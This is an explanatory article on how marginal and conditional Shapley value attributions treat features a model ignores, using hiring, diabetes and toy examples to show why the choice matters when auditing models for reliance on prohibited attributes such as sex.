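# Do Shapley attributions credit features a model never uses? What this means for auditing models for prohibited attributes

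## The audit question and the Shapley value

Shapley attributions are scores that divide one output of a machine-learning model among its inputs. The method comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group should split what its members earn together. Auditors now use it to check whether a model relies on legally prohibited characteristics such as race or sex. Suppose a moving company scores job applicants with a model that receives their lifting ability and postcode, but not their sex. An auditor adds a column for sex to the applicant data, runs a Shapley attribution over all three columns, and finds that sex gets a sizeable score.

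Whether that score is a mistake depends on how the attribution method treats missing features. Every Shapley calculation has to estimate what the model would output if only some of the inputs were known. Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs using their statistical relationship to the known ones. If women in the data lift less on average, knowing that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score, so sex receives credit even though the model never uses it. Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, so sex receives exactly zero. Both methods would give sex zero if it had no statistical relationship to the model's inputs.

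*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick) uses the example of a moving company because gender and lifting ability are correlated with each other and with being hired, but the law may treat them very differently, since a company might defend hiring on strength as a business necessity. An audit therefore has to establish which of the two the model uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. A firm requires that its model not use a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it, but the conditional version of the Shapley value still gives the feature enough credit to convince a reader that the model is sensitive to it.

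### Features, proxies and dependence

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of values and returns one number, such as a score between 0 (do not hire) and 1 (hire). Each entry in the list is a feature. The moving company's model does not take sex as an input. The auditor added it as a feature, which is harmless because we can treat the model as a function of three inputs whose output never depends on the third. An ignored feature is one whose value never changes the output when all the other inputs stay fixed.

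A prohibited attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision may not lawfully rest on. What "rest on" means is a legal question with more than one answer. A proxy is a feature that carries statistical information about a prohibited attribute, whether or not the model uses it. Calling a feature a proxy does not imply that using it is wrong. For example, lifting ability is a proxy for sex, but some jobs require it. Because of proxies, a firm cannot rule out discrimination just by withholding the prohibited attribute from its model, as Datta and colleagues point out.

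"Statistical information" is broader than correlation, which usually measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities and can miss relations of other shapes. Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from postcodes 1, 2 and 3, and women make up 80% of applicants in postcodes 1 and 3 but 20% in postcode 2. The linear correlation between postcode number and sex is zero, because the share of women falls and then rises by the same amount. But knowing that an applicant lives in postcode 2 still gives good reason to guess that the applicant is a man. Any such relation, linear or not, is called dependence. Papers on attribution often write "correlation" when they mean dependence, and Merrick and Taly (2019) note their use of the word this way in a footnote to *The Explanation Game*.

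Dependence between features also explains why the marginal and conditional Shapley values differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give mutual independence of all the features as the condition for the two to agree. A weaker condition is enough to remove the credit given to sex, namely that sex is independent of lifting ability and postcode jointly. Real applicant data will rarely meet even this weaker condition.

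The meaning of an unearned score depends on which feature receives it. If the model ignores sex but sex gets a score, as in the auditor's report, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses sex directly, though the score may still be a fair sign that the model uses a proxy. Now suppose the model receives sex and bases its decisions only on that. Any credit given to a proxy such as lifting ability makes those decisions look partly based on strength, which makes the company look better than it should. If postcode gets the credit instead, the auditor may wrongly accuse the company of sorting people by neighbourhood.

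### The formula, and a game with two players

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Call the set of all employees $N$ and their number $n$. The value function $v(S)$ gives the profit when exactly the employees in the set $S$ turn up. If employee $i$ then joins them, profit changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions over every set that $i$ could join:

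$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights in the formula are probabilities. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each is credited with the change in $v$ when they enter. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have the members of $S$ entering before $i$ and everyone else after, so the fraction in the formula is the probability that $i$ finds exactly $S$ in the room. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

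Shapley values always add up to the total being divided, and a player who never changes $v$ gets zero. When two players contribute the same thing, the one added first gets all the credit for it and the other gets none. Averaging over orders therefore splits the credit between them, which is how a feature the model ignores gets credit.

In a small population from Merrick and Taly, five of every ten applicants are men who lift well, four are men who do not, and one is a woman who does not. This example leaves out postcode. The model scores good lifters 1 and everyone else 0, so the average score is 0.5. The woman scores 0, and the Shapley value divides her shortfall of 0.5 between two players, sex and lifting ability. For the conditional version, $v(S)$ is the average score of the applicants who match her on the features in $S$, minus the overall average of 0.5.

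- **Sex arrives first.** The average score among women is 0, so $v$ drops from 0 to −0.5 and sex takes the entire −0.5. Her lifting ability, arriving next, changes nothing.
- **Lifting ability arrives first.** The average score among poor lifters is 0 as well, so lifting takes −0.5 and sex changes nothing.

Each order has probability one half, so sex and lifting ability each get −0.25. This attributes half of the woman's rejection to her sex, although the model never received it. The marginal version keeps her sex fixed and draws lifting ability from all ten applicants. The expected score then stays at 0.5 when sex is added first. Sex gets 0 in both orders, and lifting ability gets the full −0.5.

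This population is extreme because knowing that an applicant is a woman is enough to know whether she lifts well. For a man who lifts well, the same conditional calculation attributes only about 0.03 out of 0.5 to sex.

Merrick and Taly built the population for a different model, one that hires every man and ignores lifting ability. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.1 above the average of 0.9, and the conditional Shapley value attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability. They call this misleading from a fairness perspective, which seems right, because the model uses only sex but the attributions make lifting ability look equally important.

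The effect also occurs outside toy populations. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, yet conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. Some of that credit may come from sparse data, since few patients share exactly the same measurements. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that does not use body mass index. Conditional attributions still rank body mass index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which do affect the prediction.

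### From Shapley to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an assessment, made before play begins, of what a player can expect from a game, and mentions early applications in economics and politics. Voting is the standard political example. In a US presidential election, the states are players with different numbers of electors, and a swing state can have more power over the result than a bigger state whose winner is almost certain.

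Statisticians later used the same rule to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, refitting the regression on every subset of them. Other researchers applied the rule to single predictions instead of the fit of a whole model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP (for "SHapley Additive exPlanations") and listed three earlier methods built on the Shapley value, including the one by Datta and colleagues. They also showed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that only the Shapley value gives terms with a short list of desirable properties.

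That uniqueness result assumes a given game, but a model alone doesn't define one. A model needs a full list of inputs, whereas $v$ has to accept any subset, so somebody has to decide what the output is when inputs are missing. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$, which is the conditional version. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they offered approximations. One treats the features as independent, which gives the marginal version.

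As a result, "SHAP" can refer to two different quantities. For the model that hires every man, Merrick and Taly report that SHAP as defined gives the ignored lifting feature 0.05, while Kernel SHAP, an approximation from the same 2017 paper, gives it 0. Both values are exact, so more computation will not make them agree. If an audit report names its method only as "SHAP", readers cannot tell whether an ignored feature could receive a nonzero score.

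Many firms could make that omission. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority that drew 118 responses, reports that 81% of firms using AI had some explainability method and 64% used Shapley additive explanations. The survey does not distinguish the marginal version from the conditional one.

### One decision or the whole model

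The attributions described so far are local. They divide the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the features, and each can be positive or negative. An auditor usually wants to know about the model as a whole. The common approach is to compute local attributions for everyone in a dataset, then average their absolute values for each feature. These averages are called global attributions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows them as a bar chart with one bar per feature.

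The signs have to go because otherwise the credits can cancel. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's local attribution is its weight times the distance between the person's value and the average value, and those distances sum to zero over the population. But dropping the signs has a cost in an audit, and the model that hires every man shows it. These are the conditional attributions for all ten applicants:

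| Applicant | Number | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, lifts well | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Man, does not lift well | 4 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Woman, does not lift well | 1 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| Average of absolute values | 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Lifting ability has a conditional Shapley value of +0.05 for half the applicants and −0.05 for the other half, so its average is zero. But the global chart averages absolute values, which cannot cancel. Lifting ability therefore has a bar of 0.05, nearly a third of the bar for sex, even though the model ignores lifting ability. Any ignored feature will have a bar on the chart if its conditional Shapley value is nonzero for even one applicant.

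Averaging also hides large effects on individuals. Lundberg and colleagues found that medical measurements with low global importance could matter a great deal for particular people, because abnormal readings are rare and an average spreads their effect over everyone with a normal one. Similarly, sex accounts for −0.85 of the result for the woman in the table, but its bar in the chart is only 0.17. Datta and colleagues treat the two requests separately, with personal reports for someone who wants to know the reasons for a decision and aggregate reports for an oversight agency. If the woman complains, the auditor needs her row of the table rather than the bar chart.

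## The null player axiom concerns the game, not the model

In the moving company example, conditional Shapley values attributed half of the woman's rejection to her sex, although the model never received it. This is consistent with the null player axiom, a defining property of the Shapley value under which a player who contributes nothing to a game gets nothing. Sex contributes to the game that the conditional version builds from the model, so the axiom doesn't require its attribution to be zero.

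### Four axioms and one rule

A rule for dividing credit takes a game $v$, with $v(\emptyset)=0$, and returns a number $\phi_i(v)$ for each player $i$. An axiom is a condition that the rule has to meet in every game. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, give the four that machine-learning papers usually cite:

- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to what all the players achieve together: $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
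- **Symmetry.** If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every set $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- **Additivity.** For any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$, where $(v+w)(S)=v(S)+w(S)$.
- **Null player.** If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every set $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives each player a weighted average of that player's marginal contributions, so a null player gets zero because all of its marginal contributions are zero.

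The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms is also short. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, build it from unanimity games. The unanimity game $u_R$ has value 1 if every member of $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $R$ are null players, so they get zero credit. Members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the value equally. The same reasoning covers any multiple of $u_R$. Every game is a sum of such multiples, so additivity fixes the credits in every game.

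The woman's rejection shows the proof at work. In the conditional game, sex alone, lifting ability alone and the two together are each worth −0.5, which gives

$$v=-0.5\,u_{\{\text{sex}\}}-0.5\,u_{\{\text{lifting}\}}+0.5\,u_{\{\text{sex, lifting}\}}$$

Sex is a null player in the lifting game, so it gets nothing from that game. It gets −0.5 from the game it plays alone and +0.25 as its half of the joint game, for a total of −0.25. In the marginal version, the whole game is $-0.5\,u_{\{\text{lifting}\}}$, so sex gets zero. The axioms hold in both versions, and the attributions to sex differ because the games differ.

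The theorem is stated for all possible games, but its uniqueness result also holds for the single game an auditor has. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms still determine the Shapley value of a game $v$ if they apply only to sums and differences of its subgames, the smaller games that $v$ defines on subsets of the players. But $v$ itself must still be given. Fryer and colleagues make this point about machine learning generally, and criticize an "over-reliance on axiomatic 'guarantees'" in papers that use Shapley values to select features.

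### Two functions called by one name

An audit involves two functions, the model $f$ and the value function $v$, which is built from $f$ and usually also from data. The null player axiom is stated only in terms of $v$.

Sundararajan and Najmi state a different requirement, which they call Dummy, and it mentions only $f$. A feature $i$ is a dummy if

$$f(x_i;\,x_{N\setminus i})=f(x'_i;\,x_{N\setminus i})$$

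for any two values $x_i$ and $x'_i$ and every setting of the other features. This is the ignored feature of the moving company example. An attribution method satisfies the Dummy axiom if it gives every such feature zero.

Papers use the word "dummy" differently. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) uses it for what this report calls a null player. Gevaert and Saeys use it for a player who adds the same amount to every set, whether or not that amount is zero, and they call the separate requirement on the model "Functional Null". Chen and colleagues warn readers not to conflate axioms about the game with axioms about the model, which is good advice because the same word can refer to either.

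It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Shapley values give every null player zero.
2. A feature that the model ignores is a null player.
3. Therefore Shapley values give every ignored feature zero.

The argument goes from the null player axiom to the Dummy axiom. Its form is valid, so its soundness depends on whether a feature the model ignores is a null player, which depends on how $v$ handles missing inputs.

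Take a feature $i$ that $f$ ignores. In the marginal version, adding $i$ to a set $S$ fixes one more input of the model at the person's own value, and the output doesn't depend on that input. So $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, and $i$ is a null player. In the conditional version, the contribution of $i$ is

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_i=x_i]-E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The value $x_i$ still has no effect as an input, but it now also provides evidence about the missing features. If the model uses one of those features, the expected output can change. This violates none of the axioms. The null player axiom still holds for $v$, but an auditor can't rely on it to give zero attribution to features the model ignores.

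A player is null only if it adds nothing to every coalition it could join. An ignored feature adds nothing once all the other features are known, because they already determine the model's output, so it can earn credit only by joining before some of them. Fryer and colleagues give the example of three passengers who share a taxi along one route, where the fare is 3, 7 or 10 depending on who in the cab lives furthest out. If the furthest passenger rides, the other two add nothing to the fare. They are still not null players, since either would generate a fare alone, and the Shapley value splits the 10 into 1, 3 and 6. An ignored feature in a conditional game is in much the same position as the two passengers who live closer in.

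Published descriptions of the axiom often fail to distinguish the model from the game. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that a feature gets zero if it does not change the prediction, whatever other features accompany it, and that a nonzero value for a feature with no influence "would be very odd". This is correct if "change the prediction" means changing $v$, but if it means changing the output of $f$, it is false for conditional Shapley values, which their paper sets out to estimate. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a paper on fairness auditing, defines both the marginal and the conditional version. It lists "uninformativeness" among the properties that only the Shapley value satisfies, but words this property in terms of the model, which suits only the marginal version.

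### An ignored feature with half the credit

Sundararajan and Najmi show the failure with a model of two features, $f(x,y)=y^2$, which ignores $x$. Only three combinations of values occur, one of them with a small probability $\epsilon$:

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f=y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The input to explain is $x=5$, $y=5$, where the model returns 25. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, the average output is about 2.5, the midpoint of 1 and 4. That leaves about 22.5 to divide between $x$ and $y$.

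In the conditional game, suppose $x$ is added first. The only combination with $x=5$ also has $y=5$, so the expected output rises from 2.5 to 25 and $x$ is credited with the full increase of 22.5. Adding $y$ then changes nothing. If $y$ is added first, it is credited with 22.5 and $x$ with 0. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 11.25, so the feature the model ignores receives as much credit as the only feature it uses.

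The marginal game keeps $x$ at 5 and draws $y$ from all three rows. The average of $y^2$ is still 2.5, so $x$ contributes nothing in either order, and $y$ gets all 22.5.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the input. For the two common rows, learning that $x=1$ rules out only the rare row, and $x$ gets about $-11.25\,\epsilon$, which is close to zero. An auditor who checked only ordinary cases might therefore wrongly conclude that the conditional version respects the Dummy axiom.

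An ignored feature can receive credit even when the model's output equals its average. Gevaert and Saeys take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$. At the input $(0,1)$, the output is 0, which is also its average. The conditional version still gives the ignored feature $x_2$ a credit of $\sigma/2$ and the used feature $x_1$ a credit of $-\sigma/2$. (Their paper prints the credit for $x_2$ with a minus sign, but the Shapley formula gives a plus.) These credits satisfy efficiency, which here requires only that they sum to zero.

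The auditor's choice of columns can therefore affect conditional attributions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* proves that adding or removing any number of null players leaves every other player's Shapley value unchanged. In a conditional game, however, adding a feature the model ignores can change the other features' values. In the example above, $y$ gets 22.5 when it is the only player and 11.25 once $x$ is added. Likewise, adding a column for sex to the moving company's data doesn't change the model's scores, but it may reduce the credit that lifting ability gets in the conditional attributions.

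The same point undercuts a second failure that Sundararajan and Najmi report. They argue that conditional Shapley values are not additive in the model, and compare attributions for $y^2$, for $x$ and for $y^2+x$ at the same input. For the separate functions, they treat only the feature that appears in each as a player, so $y$ gets 22.5 from $y^2$ and 0 from $x$. For the sum, they treat both features as players, and $y$ gets 13.25. But if both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. Unlike the Dummy axiom, additivity carries over from the game to the model, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

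### The diabetes model

The diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained is a useful test case because its coefficients show which features it ignores. They used Lasso regression, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on data from 442 patients with ten features each: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The model predicts how far the disease has progressed a year later. Its three nonzero coefficients are 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the serum measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. It ignores the other seven features, including sex.

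They then computed attributions for 20 patients. Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features with values from one fixed reference input, gave zero to all seven features that the model ignored but the conditional version had credited.

 

It is hard to tell how much of the conditional credit comes from sparse data and how much from dependence between features. To estimate a conditional expectation, Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over patients who matched on the known features. If each of a patient's values is unique, any single feature identifies that patient. The first feature added then accounts for the whole gap between the average output and that patient's output, so all ten features get equal credit, whether or not the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of random noise in the data would make every patient's values unique, giving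 sex and body mass index identical scores even if the features were independent in the wider population. They also tried matching patients whose values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the attributions changed, and they found no clear way to choose the margin. The study therefore shows unused features receiving credit on real data, but it is weak evidence about how much credit they would get from dependence alone.

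Their warning about fairness analysis, that such credit could lead a reader to think a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores, applies whatever the amount of credit. Any reader who takes a nonzero score as proof of sensitivity is relying on the Dummy axiom, which the conditional version doesn't satisfy. But Gevaert and Saeys use their Functional Null axiom to describe what a method guarantees, and don't require every good method to satisfy it. They note that in some settings people may prefer to credit an ignored feature for its indirect influence through a correlated one.

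An auditor who wants the guarantee has to impose it on $f$ directly. Rewording the four axioms is not enough, because Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy them when features are continuous. They add two conditions: changing a feature's units must not change its credit, and raising a feature must not lower its credit if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Only baseline Shapley satisfies the axioms and both conditions. Averaging it over many reference inputs drawn from the data gives the marginal version, which still satisfies the Dummy axiom.

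### Should a null player get zero at all?

Game theorists have questioned the null player axiom itself, mostly on moral grounds. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, object that it makes productive contribution the only basis for a share, excluding claims based on need or membership. Applied to a national economy, it would justify giving unemployed people nothing.

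Their replacement, null player neutrality, is weaker. Suppose player $i$ is null in two games $w$ and $u$, and the full set of players achieves the same total in both. Then adding either game to a third game $v$ must have the same effect on $i$'s credit:

$$w(N)=u(N)\;\Rightarrow\;\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v+u)$$

A null player may therefore benefit from a larger total, but the way in which the others produced it must not matter. For three or more players, Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that this condition, together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus scaling), allows exactly the rules of the form

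$$\phi_i(v)=\alpha\,\frac{v(N)}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}(v)$$

for any real number $\alpha$. Each rule mixes the Shapley value with an equal split. A null player gets $\alpha\,v(N)/n$, so insisting on zero forces $\alpha=0$ and brings back the Shapley value. Other rules compensate null players differently. The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, replaces a player's own marginal contribution with the average contribution in the group, so that null players gain from having productive partners.

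The moral case is reasonable for people, but it doesn't carry over to columns in a dataset, which have no needs. In an audit, the mixed rules would mostly add noise. Suppose the moving company's attribution has three players (sex, lifting ability and postcode) and the woman's shortfall is −0.5. With $\alpha=1/2$, sex would get about −0.08 even in the marginal version, where it is a null player. Any other null player would get the same amount, including a column of random numbers.

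Auditors want the strict form because it makes a nonzero score informative. If null players always get zero, a feature with a nonzero exact score must have changed $v$ when added to at least one set. In the marginal version, this means that the model's output responds to that feature somewhere. In the conditional version, it means only that the feature carried information about the output. But Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) stress in *Null importance* that a zero score does not show that a player contributed nothing, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.

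*ESENSC* (2026) addresses the same issue in a faster alternative to SHAP. An early form of the rule shares leftover credit equally among all features, including null players. The paper calls this a key drawback and modifies the rule to give null players zero. But the modified rule can also give zero to some features that are not null players, which makes it a bad choice for an auditor if one of them is a prohibited attribute.

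## How absent features are filled in

An ignored feature gets zero credit if it is a null player in the game that the auditor builds from the model. Researchers have proposed several versions of this game. When every feature is present, they all return the model's output for the person whose score the auditor wants to explain. They differ in how they fill in absent features.

In the formulas below, $x$ is that person's list of values, $x_S$ is the part of $x$ covering the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of all other features. $X$ is the list of values for a person picked at random from the data. Some earlier examples subtracted the average score from $v$ so that $v(\emptyset)=0$. The formulas here omit this subtraction because Shapley values depend only on changes in $v$.

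### A single reference person

The simplest method takes the absent values from one fixed reference input $r$, which most papers call a baseline:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})$$

As in the marginal game, a feature the model ignores is a null player here because adding it changes only an input that doesn't affect the output. This reasoning requires no assumption about the data, so it holds however strongly the features depend on one another.

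A feature that the model uses also gets zero credit whenever the person and the reference have the same value for it. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender, and a reference input of all zeros. A man's gender gets zero credit if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model's predictions are identical under both codings.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this effect deliberately, by comparing a rejected borrower with a reference that shares the borrower's unchangeable features, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the borrower can change. That may help the borrower, but in an audit the same choice would give race and sex a score of zero for every model.

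### A random person from the data

The marginal version replaces the single reference with an average over many:

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$$

To compute this version, an auditor takes each row of the data, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the person's own values, runs the model and averages the outputs. Many papers call it interventional because the auditor sets the model's inputs directly. Chen and colleagues stress that the intervention changes only these inputs, not the things in the world they describe.

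Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution for any reference distribution, whether it covers the whole dataset or a chosen part of it. The marginal Shapley value is the average of single-reference Shapley values, each of which is zero for such a feature, so the attribution is exactly zero even in a small sample.

Scores for features the model uses have sampling error. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals in one hour. With 100 reference rows, the 95% confidence interval for the hour-of-day score ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set instead, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

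Attributions also depend on which people are used as references. For a rejected applicant at the lender Lending Club, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when Merrick and Taly used all applicants as references. When they used only accepted applicants, the three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applicants, because someone asking about a rejection has little interest in how they differ from other rejected people. An auditor also has reason to check the reference group, because if it contains only men, sex gets zero for every man, whatever the model does.

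### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta and colleagues designed their method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), for auditors who can run a model but can't see inside it. In their example, a moving company's classifier approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the approval rate doesn't change. The rate rises when the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, so the analyst concludes that lifting ability influences women's results more than gender does.

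The general definition lets the auditor choose a quantity of interest $Q$ and measure how much it changes after randomising a set of inputs $S$:

$$\iota(S)=Q(X)-Q(X_{\bar S},\,U_S)$$

Here $U$ is a second person, picked independently of the first. $Q$ can be one person's result, a group's approval rate, or the gap in approval rates between two groups. The gap is especially useful for audits, because a feature that strongly influences it is a proxy that also helps cause the gap. A proxy that the model ignores has no influence on the gap.

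Randomising one input at a time can miss the influence that features have in combination. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either feature alone has no effect. Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated in a standard income dataset, no single input had any influence on the classification. They therefore randomise sets of inputs and use the Shapley value to divide the influence among the individual inputs.

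For one person's score, QII gives the same result as the marginal Shapley value. QII starts with all of the person's values in place and randomises them one by one, while the marginal game starts with none of them and adds them one by one. The results match because reversing the order turns one process into the other, and the Shapley value weights every order equally.

Later papers describe QII differently. Merrick and Taly and Sundararajan and Najmi both present it as drawing each absent feature separately from that feature's own distribution, which is known as the product of marginals:

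$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,\,X'_{\bar S})],\qquad \text{each } X'_j \text{ from a different random person}$$

The original definition for sets instead takes all the replaced values from the same random person, which preserves the relations among them. The product of marginals is also a reference distribution, so it too gives ignored features zero credit, but it can change the credit of the features a model uses. Merrick and Taly consider a model that hires only men who lift well, in the ten-applicant population described earlier. For a man who lifts well, the marginal version gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting ability, while the product of marginals gives 0.075 and 0.475. The totals differ because drawing sex and lifting ability separately creates some women who lift well, whom the model rejects, and this lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.45.

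Some versions draw absent values uniformly from each feature's whole range. A feature the model ignores still gets zero, but the comparison can become absurd. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. For a person with no capital gains, that feature got −0.79, nearly all of the attribution, because almost every uniformly drawn reference had some gains, even though over 90% of the people in the dataset had none.

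### People who share the known values

The conditional version averages the model's output over people who match the known features:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses a small table of data to contrast the marginal and conditional calculations. The marginal calculation keeps every row and overwrites the known columns with the known values. The conditional calculation keeps only the rows that already match those values, unchanged.

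In this game, an ignored feature $i$ is a null player exactly when, for every set $S$ of other features,

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_i=x_i]=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Learning the person's value of $i$ must never change the expected output, whichever other features the auditor already knows. With ten features, that means 512 conditions. They all hold if $i$ is independent of the other features jointly, but they can also hold when it isn't.

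Suppose, for example, that a model ignores sex and scores the three equally common postcodes from the first section 0, 0.5 and 1. Women make up 80% of applicants in postcodes 1 and 3 and 20% in postcode 2, so sex and postcode are dependent. But the average score is 0.5 among women, among men and overall. Learning an applicant's sex doesn't change the expected score, so sex is a null player and gets zero attribution.

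Now suppose the model gives a score of 1 to postcode 2 and 0 to the others. The average score is 1/3 overall, 1/9 among women and 2/3 among men. Sex is credited with the difference between the group's average and the overall average when it joins before postcode, and with nothing when it joins after. Averaging the two gives about −0.11 for each woman and 0.17 for each man. The data are the same in both cases, including the zero linear correlation between sex and postcode number, so the credit depends on whether sex predicts the part of the data that the model uses.

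Independence among all the features makes the conditional and marginal versions equal for every model. The proof takes two steps:

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The first equality always holds, because everyone in the average has the values $x_S$. The second holds if the absent features are independent of the present ones, because conditioning on the present features then doesn't change the distribution of the absent ones. The two games then have the same value for every set, so their Shapley values are equal.

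*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, where each feature has mean zero and the person has the value 1 on all three. With independent features, both versions give credits of 1, 2 and 3. When the features are correlated, the conditional version shares credit among them, and how much it shares depends on the strength of the correlation.

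Conditional values are also harder to compute, because nobody knows the true conditional distributions for real data. Chen and colleagues review ways to estimate them. An analyst can average over people with similar values, assume a normal distribution, train a generative model to produce plausible absent values, or train a surrogate model that predicts the original model's output from partial inputs. Chen and colleagues favour the last two, but say the quality of any estimate is hard to check. A nonzero conditional score for an ignored feature may therefore come from real dependence, estimation error or both.

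### Retraining without the absent features

A model can also do without a feature because its developer trained it without one. This gives the value function

$$v(S)=f_S(x_S)$$

where $f_S$ is a new model trained only on the features in $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi trace this approach to explaining single predictions to a 2009 paper by Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Šikonja, which retrained the model on every possible subset.

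A feature the model ignores need not be a null player here. The moving company's full model may ignore sex because it can use lifting ability instead. A model trained on sex alone has no other feature to use, so it will learn that women in the data are hired less often. Sex then gets credit in every order where it is added first, even though the model being audited doesn't use it.

Chen and colleagues note that this method gives exactly the conditional expectations if every retrained model makes the best possible predictions. Real models don't predict that well, so a column of random numbers could get some credit when a model trained on it picks up chance patterns. The method is also an awkward fit for auditing the model a firm uses, because the retrained models are different models.

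A check that takes less compute is to retrain the model once, without the prohibited attribute, and see whether the scores change. This measures only what the attribute adds when all the other features are already included. If another feature can substitute for the attribute, the scores may barely change even though the original model relied on it heavily.

### The model that hires only men

The first section gave the conditional attributions for the model from Merrick and Taly that hires every man and ignores lifting ability. The calculation behind them shows where the conditional and marginal games differ. The population is as follows:

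| Sex | Lifts well | Probability | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| Woman | Yes | 0.0 | 0 |
| Man | No | 0.4 | 1 |
| Man | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |

Take a man who lifts well. His score is 1 and the average is 0.9, so there is 0.1 to divide. The conditional and marginal games assign these values to each set of features:

| Features present | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
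| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sex only | 1 | 1 |
| Lifting ability only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The games give different values only when lifting ability is the only feature present. All the good lifters in the population are men, so their average score is 1. The marginal game instead treats all ten applicants as good lifters and keeps their sex unchanged. Nine are still men, so the average stays at 0.9.

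In the conditional game, whichever feature joins first raises $v$ by 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each. In the marginal game, sex adds 0.1 in both orders and lifting ability adds nothing, so sex gets 0.10 and lifting ability gets 0.

Averaging over single references gives the same marginal result. This applicant's sex gets an attribution of 0 when the reference is any of the nine men, because he is also a man, and 1 when the reference is the one woman. The average over the ten references is 0.10.

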